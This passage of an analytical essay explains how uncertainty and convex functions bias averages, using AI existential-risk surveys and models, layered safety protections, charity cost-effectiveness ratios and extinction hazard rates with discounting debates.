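The method is also sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0 percent makes the geometric mean zero, so Bates replaced every 0 with 1 percent and every 100 with 99 percent. When he removed the lowest 10 percent of answers, his main estimate rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

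These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, as they record what 42 forum readers thought in 2022. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a far larger survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median risk of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so the choice of average again matters a great deal.

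### Whether the spread should change plans

Bates's main reply to his critics was that the spread matters for strategy whichever average one prefers. He compared this to buying a house in an area where some houses have faulty wiring. An estate agent may say that the risk of fire is 10 percent a year, but a builder explains that it is 50 percent if a certain electrician did the wiring and 1 percent otherwise. The sensible response is to find out who did it. If it was the bad electrician, the owner should replace the wiring or sell the house, and if not, the owner can save money on insurance. Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

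This argument about the value of information is sound and doesn't depend on the 1.6 percent, but it requires the spread to reflect something people can discover. Rheingans-Yoo noted that one can split the same 10 percent risk in many ways, such as an even chance of 9.9 or 10.1 percent, or an even chance of 1 or 19 percent. Which split is useful depends on what people can learn and what they can change.

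The large share of simulated worlds with a risk below 3 percent is not good evidence that we probably live in a safe world, because the survey doesn't distinguish between different reasons for the same estimate. One respondent might say 50 percent because the outcome depends on future events that nobody can predict, and another because the problem is either very easy or almost impossible and they don't know which. Research could resolve the second respondent's uncertainty but not the first's.

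### Models in which every step must happen

Some critics objected that Carlsmith's model, like any model in which every step must happen, tends to produce low estimates. People are reluctant to give answers near 100 percent, and ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to only 11 percent. Respondents may also not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and so give the later steps too low a probability.

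The model also leaves out other routes to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the total risk as the risk by way of a specified catastrophe plus the risk without it, for instance from a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate was much too low.

Bates answered that critics who see many separate routes to catastrophe should publish a model of them. He had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. His demand is reasonable, but the omitted routes are no less likely because nobody has published a model of them. The critics' objection also has nothing to do with convexity. Multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, and the errors come from the numbers people supply and the routes they omit. According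 to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts still dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

Models of safety measures have the same problems. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model with four layers of protection: technical barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on developing it, success in giving it safe goals, and human oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so if each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25 percent.

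Grossi notes that many methods of oversight would themselves rely on AI with safe goals. If half of them do, that half is useless once the third layer has failed, so the chance that oversight fails rises to 75 percent and the total risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. If a third of the methods rely on safe AI and another third on a ban, the total is 10.4 percent. But there may also be protections that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown layer with a 50 percent chance of failure halves the original 6.25 percent to 3.1 percent, and adding four reduces it to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a specific number. His 50 percent figures represent ignorance, so these calculations show how much the result depends on the model's structure and aren't evidence for any particular risk.

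Shared weaknesses matter even more when there are many layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. Ten independent techniques would fail together once in 10 billion cases. But if they had the same weakness and always failed together, the risk would be 10 percent, ten times that of the single technique.

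*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two further numbers so that the uncertainty isn't reduced to one probability. "Belief" measures the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and "Plausibility" is one minus the evidence that it won't. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one side with a star, and its Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too.

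Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05 percent, and differ only in how much evidence they see against extinction and how much they think they don't know. The extra numbers could help locate such disagreements, but they don't make experts' views easier to combine. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32 percent if the rest of each view is ignorance, and about 4 percent under one common rule if the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give very different and even paradoxical results.

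### Growth with an uncertain doubling time

Jensen's inequality applies to forecasts of exponential growth, such as growth in the computing power AI developers use. Suppose the amount doubles every 4 months or every 8 months, with equal probability. Over two years it grows 64-fold or 8-fold, an average of 36-fold, but a forecast based on the average doubling time of 6 months gives only 16-fold growth. That forecast is too low because the growth factor is a convex function of the doubling time. The time needed to reach a fixed level is proportional to the doubling time, so a forecast of that time does not have this bias. Sixteen-fold growth takes four doublings, which is 16 or 32 months, and the average of 24 months matches the forecast from the 6-month doubling time. A forecaster can therefore use the average doubling time to find the expected date of a milestone, but not the expected level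 on a given date.

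## Estimates of impact: uncertain costs, effects and survival

Charity evaluators usually express impact as a ratio, such as dollars per life saved or lives saved per million dollars. Without uncertainty, each ratio is the inverse of the other, after adjusting for units. But 1/x is convex for positive x, so when the ratio is uncertain, the average of one is no longer the inverse of the average of the other. Humanity's expected survival time in years is likewise the inverse of a constant yearly extinction risk. When that risk is uncertain, the average survival time can be enormously longer than the inverse of the average risk.

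### Cost per benefit and benefit per cost

Arad (2023), in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, considers a fixed-cost intervention that is equally likely to yield 1 or 10 healthy life-years, an average of 5.5. If it costs $1,000, the cost per life-year is either $1,000 or $100, which averages $550. Inverting that average gives only 1.8 life-years per $1,000, so the average cost per life-year makes the intervention look three times worse than it is.

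The gap grows quickly with uncertainty. If the effect X is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed, with variance σ²), then the average of 1/X is e^(σ²) times the inverse of the average of X. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of the possible effects lie within a sevenfold range, and the two results differ by a factor of 2.7. With σ = 2, both the range and the difference are 55-fold. If there is any chance that the effect is exactly zero, the average cost per unit of effect is infinite or undefined, however good the intervention is otherwise.

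Simulation software makes this mistake easy. The forum post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* (2022) gives the example of a $10,000 intervention that saves 1, 100 or 199 lives with equal probability. The intervention saves 100 lives on average, which works out to $100 per life, but Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for uncertain quantities, reports a mean cost of $3,400 per life.

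The post also lists three published estimates that depended on the choice of ratio. The choice changed one result by an order of magnitude in a review of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform. The other two estimates changed less: one was 54 or 31, depending on the ratio, and the other was 19 or 12.

### Fixed budgets and fixed quantities

Reporting benefit per dollar solves the problem if only the effect is uncertain. Uncertain costs are harder. In the discussion below Arad's post, a commenter compared two charities that distribute bed nets against malaria. One pays $1 per net, and the other will pay either $0.50 or $1.50, with equal probability:

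| Price per net | Nets for $100 | Bill for exactly 100 nets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100 | $100 |
| $0.50 or $1.50 | 200 or 67, average 133 | $50 or $150, average $100 |

If the budget is fixed at 100, the number of nets it buys is 100 divided by the price. This function is convex, so uncertainty about the price raises the expected number of nets above the number bought at the average price. The total cost of a fixed quantity of 100 nets is linear in the price, so its expected value is the same as the cost at the average price.

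The advantage also requires every net in the order to have the same unknown price. If the price varied independently from one net to the next, cheap and expensive nets would largely balance out, and $100 would buy about 100 nets. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives a more extreme example, in which an intervention saves one life each time and costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990. A donor with $6,000 who can repeat it at the same unknown price saves 203 lives on average. If the donor instead funds a mix of interventions, each with its own price, the money pays for about two at each price and saves six lives.

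The 203 comes almost entirely from the case in which the donor can save 600 lives at $10 each, and few real opportunities are that large. Assuming that the benefit grows in proportion to the budget is reasonable for a small donation, but not for one that would exhaust the cheap opportunities.

The post's author first argued for dividing the average cost by the average effect, then decided that this was wrong because donors usually give a fixed amount. Other commenters defended a version of the original rule for cases where total spending is uncertain. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of costing $10,000 and saving 10 lives, and a 90 percent chance of costing $1 million and causing two deaths. The expected effect is a loss of 0.8 lives, yet the average of the two ratios is almost one life saved per $10,000, because averaging the ratios gives the expensive failure far too little weight.

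Much of this dispute disappears if "cost" means total spending rather than the price of one unit. A donor with $100 for nets spends $100 at either price, so dividing expected nets by expected spending gives 1.33 nets per dollar, the same as the average ratio. For someone committed to finishing a project whatever it costs, only the expected effect divided by the expected cost gives the right answer.

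### Benefits that arrive only past a threshold

These ratios can still mislead if the next dollar achieves something very different from the last one. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that charity evaluators assume smooth returns. In their example, a farmer has to clear her field of rocks that each take two people to lift. One worker alone moves nothing, so a farmer who predicts the second worker's output from the first's will never hire anyone.

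They argue that many harmful customs work the same way. Families may continue female genital mutilation because an uncut daughter would struggle to marry while everyone else conforms. The first families to stop are worse off and change little, but once enough have stopped, the rest gain by following them. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation. A campaign against such a custom may therefore look worthless until enough families have stopped.

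The direction of the bias depends on where the average lies, as with an S-shaped curve. Suppose a custom collapses once 40 households in a village abandon it. If a campaign is equally likely to persuade 10 or 50 households, an analyst who uses the average of 30 will predict certain failure, but the chance of success is 50 percent. If the campaign is equally likely to persuade 35 or 55, an analyst who uses the average of 45 will predict certain success, but the chance is again 50 percent.

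Uncertainty about the threshold can make expected returns smooth again. If the tipping point is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100 households, each extra household adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and a donor can value it accordingly. Côté and Steuwer would answer that nobody has a good basis for these probabilities, because past cases are few and conditions differ from place to place. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it also means a failure to measure any benefit so far is weak evidence against a campaign. Côté and Steuwer accept that the problem is manageable for a project like a water treatment plant, which has known fixed costs and steady benefits once it is running.

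### How evaluators treat uncertain inputs

In *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact*, Sempere (2022) urged evaluators to replace point estimates with distributions, mainly because doing so might change the conclusion. His key example was work on the Fermi paradox, where distributions did not change the expected number of civilisations. A donor who wants the highest expected benefit needs distributions for a different reason, to check for related inputs, best guesses that aren't means, and division by uncertain quantities.

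In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2023) chose to keep ranking programmes by best guesses. It planned to add 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and, for some programmes, to run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It acknowledged that each input should in theory be a mean, and hoped that thinking about ranges would show where its staff had used a median or most likely value instead.

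GiveWell estimated that a programme distributing nets in Uganda was 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with a range from 7 to 27 times. The model divides by the cost of reaching a child under five, which has a best guess of $22 and percentiles of $18 and $30. If that cost were lognormal with those percentiles, the average of its inverse would be about 15 percent higher than the inverse of its average. The convexity bias from this input is therefore small compared with the overall uncertainty.

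A larger bias can come from choosing the programmes that look best. Random errors raise the expected value of the highest estimate, just as uncertain durations raise the expected finishing time of the slowest of several parallel tasks. The programme an evaluator picks therefore tends to fall short of its estimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed counteracting it by ranking programmes by a low percentile of each estimate's distribution, such as the 20th.

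GiveWell declined to add a second penalty because it already adjusts doubtful inputs, and penalizing them again would overcorrect. For instance, it cuts the income gain reported in a long-term study of deworming by 87 percent. This reasoning holds if the adjustments are about right, but GiveWell concedes that it can't check most of them. It also found that it had accepted some inputs too readily. For example, noisy tests of mosquitoes had led it to reduce the estimated benefit of nets by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria.

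GiveWell's impact estimates (2021, updated in November 2025) give a single cost per life saved for each of its four top programmes, ranging from $3,500 to $5,500. GiveWell rounds these figures up to the nearest $500, though it warns that such estimates are often highly uncertain. An example on the same page averages costs correctly. If $1 million saves 200 lives at $5,000 each and another $2 million saves 250 at $8,000 each, the average is $3 million divided by 450, or about $6,700 per life. A simple average of the two costs per life would give $6,500, and weighting them by the money spent would give $7,000.

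The Happier Lives Institute, which assesses charities by people's reported well-being, treats its inputs as distributions and runs simulations at several stages of an analysis. According to one of its researchers, in the comments on *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, the institute calculated its headline figures from point estimates and, as a safeguard, used the simulated range only after checking that the average of the simulated ratios was close to the ratio of the averages.

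### Survival under an uncertain hazard rate

The costs of most charities vary by far less than a factor of ten, but estimates of humanity's long-term extinction risk can differ by factors of thousands, so the same curve produces a much larger bias.

If the hazard rate, humanity's chance of extinction per year, is a constant r, the expected survival time is 1/r years. Suppose r is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, with equal probability. Humanity would survive for 100 years on average at the high rate and 10,000 at the low one, so the expected survival time is 5,050 years. Using the average rate of 0.505 percent would instead give 198 years. The median survival time is only about 340 years, because the low rate, which accounts for most of the mean, applies in just half of the cases.

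The chance of surviving t years is about e^(−rt), which shrinks much faster at the high rate. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it becomes that the rate was low all along:

| Years survived | Probability that the rate is 0.01% | Expected hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505% |
| 100 | 73% | 0.28% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.010% |

The economist Martin Weitzman proved the general result for interest rates. Economists discount future benefits because money invested today grows, so at an interest rate r, a dollar in t years is worth about e^(−rt) dollars now. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when r is uncertain, one should average these discount factors and not the rates. The effective rate at time t is then

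R(t) = Σ pᵢ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt) / Σ pᵢ e^(−rᵢt),

where pᵢ is the probability of rate rᵢ. This is an average of the possible rates in which each one's weight shrinks at its own speed. The weight of any higher rate relative to the lowest falls towards zero, so R(t) approaches the lowest rate.

This result played a large part in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. One contributor assumed a long-run extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, after two centuries of higher risk, and estimated that humanity can expect to survive another 8,200 years. Carl Shulman replied that civilisation might reach a permanently safe state, with a risk he put at roughly one in a million per century. At that rate, the expected survival time is 100 million years, so even a 50 percent chance of reaching that state adds 50 million years to the average.

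Uncertainty about the long-run rate also raises the estimate under much less optimistic assumptions. If the rate still averages 1 in 10,000 a year but is equally likely to be 1.9 or 0.1 in 10,000, the expected survival time at that stage rises from 10,000 years to about 52,600.

### Gollier's objection

The economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural calculation leads to the opposite conclusion about interest rates. Suppose a project will pay $1 million in 200 years, and the interest rate will be either 1 or 7 percent throughout, with equal probability. With continuous compounding, the most it is worth paying for the project today is:

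| Quantity averaged | Highest price | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | $335 | 4% |
| Discount factors (Weitzman) | $67,700 | 1.35% |
| Growth factors (Gollier) | $1.66 | 6.65% |

Gollier's method calculates what the money would have become if invested elsewhere. A dollar would grow to either $7.39 or $1.2 million, about $601,000 on average, so the project has to be very cheap to compete. Over longer periods, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate instead of falling towards the lowest. The growth factor is the inverse of the discount factor. As in the life-year example, averaging a quantity and averaging its inverse lead to different conclusions.

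Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the conflict by dropping the assumption that a dollar matters equally in every future. If investments returned 7 percent for two centuries, people would be vastly richer and would gain little from another dollar. Weighting each outcome by how much an extra dollar would add to well-being, and assuming that people save optimally, makes both methods give the same effective rate, which falls towards the lowest possible one. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, Weitzman's original formula is exactly right.

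The result also requires the interest rate to stay high or low permanently. Weitzman noted that if rates slowly return to a normal level, his conclusion may hold for centuries but fail over millennia.

This conflict doesn't arise for extinction, because averaging the chances of survival under each possible hazard rate doesn't depend on how people value money.

### How much probability very low rates deserve

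These survival estimates are weak because they depend almost entirely on the probability given to very low hazard rates. A 1 percent chance that the hazard rate is one in a million a year adds 10,000 years to the expected survival time, while a 0.01 percent chance adds only 100. If every rate between zero and 1 percent is equally likely, the expected survival time is infinite. Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* similarly finds that the expected present cost of climate damage can grow without limit if the discount rate has even a tiny probability of being close to zero.

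A longer expected future also doesn't necessarily make reducing risk now more valuable. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century has the same value and the same extinction risk r. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, whatever r is. A lower r makes the expected future longer but leaves less risk to remove. These two effects cancel exactly, so uncertainty about r doesn't change the value of the reduction.

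Uncertainty about the risk per century, r, does matter for an action that removes a fixed amount of risk. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001/r centuries. If r is equally likely to be 20 or 0.2 percent, the cut is worth about 25 years on average, whereas using the average risk in the formula gives one year.

Uncertainty also matters a lot if risk is high now and will fall later. Thorstad considers a risk of 20 percent per century for two centuries, then a much lower risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1 percent per century, and 160 centuries if it is 0.01 percent. If these two later risks are equally likely, the average value is 81 centuries, but calculating with the average later risk gives only 3.2.

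But Thorstad doubts that such a fall is likely. He argues that people who believe new technology makes the present dangerous need a reason to expect that still more powerful technology won't make the future even more dangerous. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a drop of several orders of magnitude. In one economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to eliminate the risk, but the danger in that model comes from consumption, while most people worried about extinction blame technology. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, which is one of the main reasons others give for expecting very low rates.

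*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects to using a single known rate of extinction risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, but using the average of the two rates gives only 0.4 percent.

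This shows that treating the rate as known can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show which low rates are credible. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán (2023) calculates the value of reducing risk under many paths the risk might follow, but leaves the probabilities of those paths to later work.

The reply to Thorstad suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author answered that the estimate was a subjective judgement, though 0.5 percent seemed too low. If such a development led to a million more years on average, a probability of 0.5 percent would add 5,000 years to the expected survival time, 5 percent would add 50,000, and 50 percent would add 500,000.
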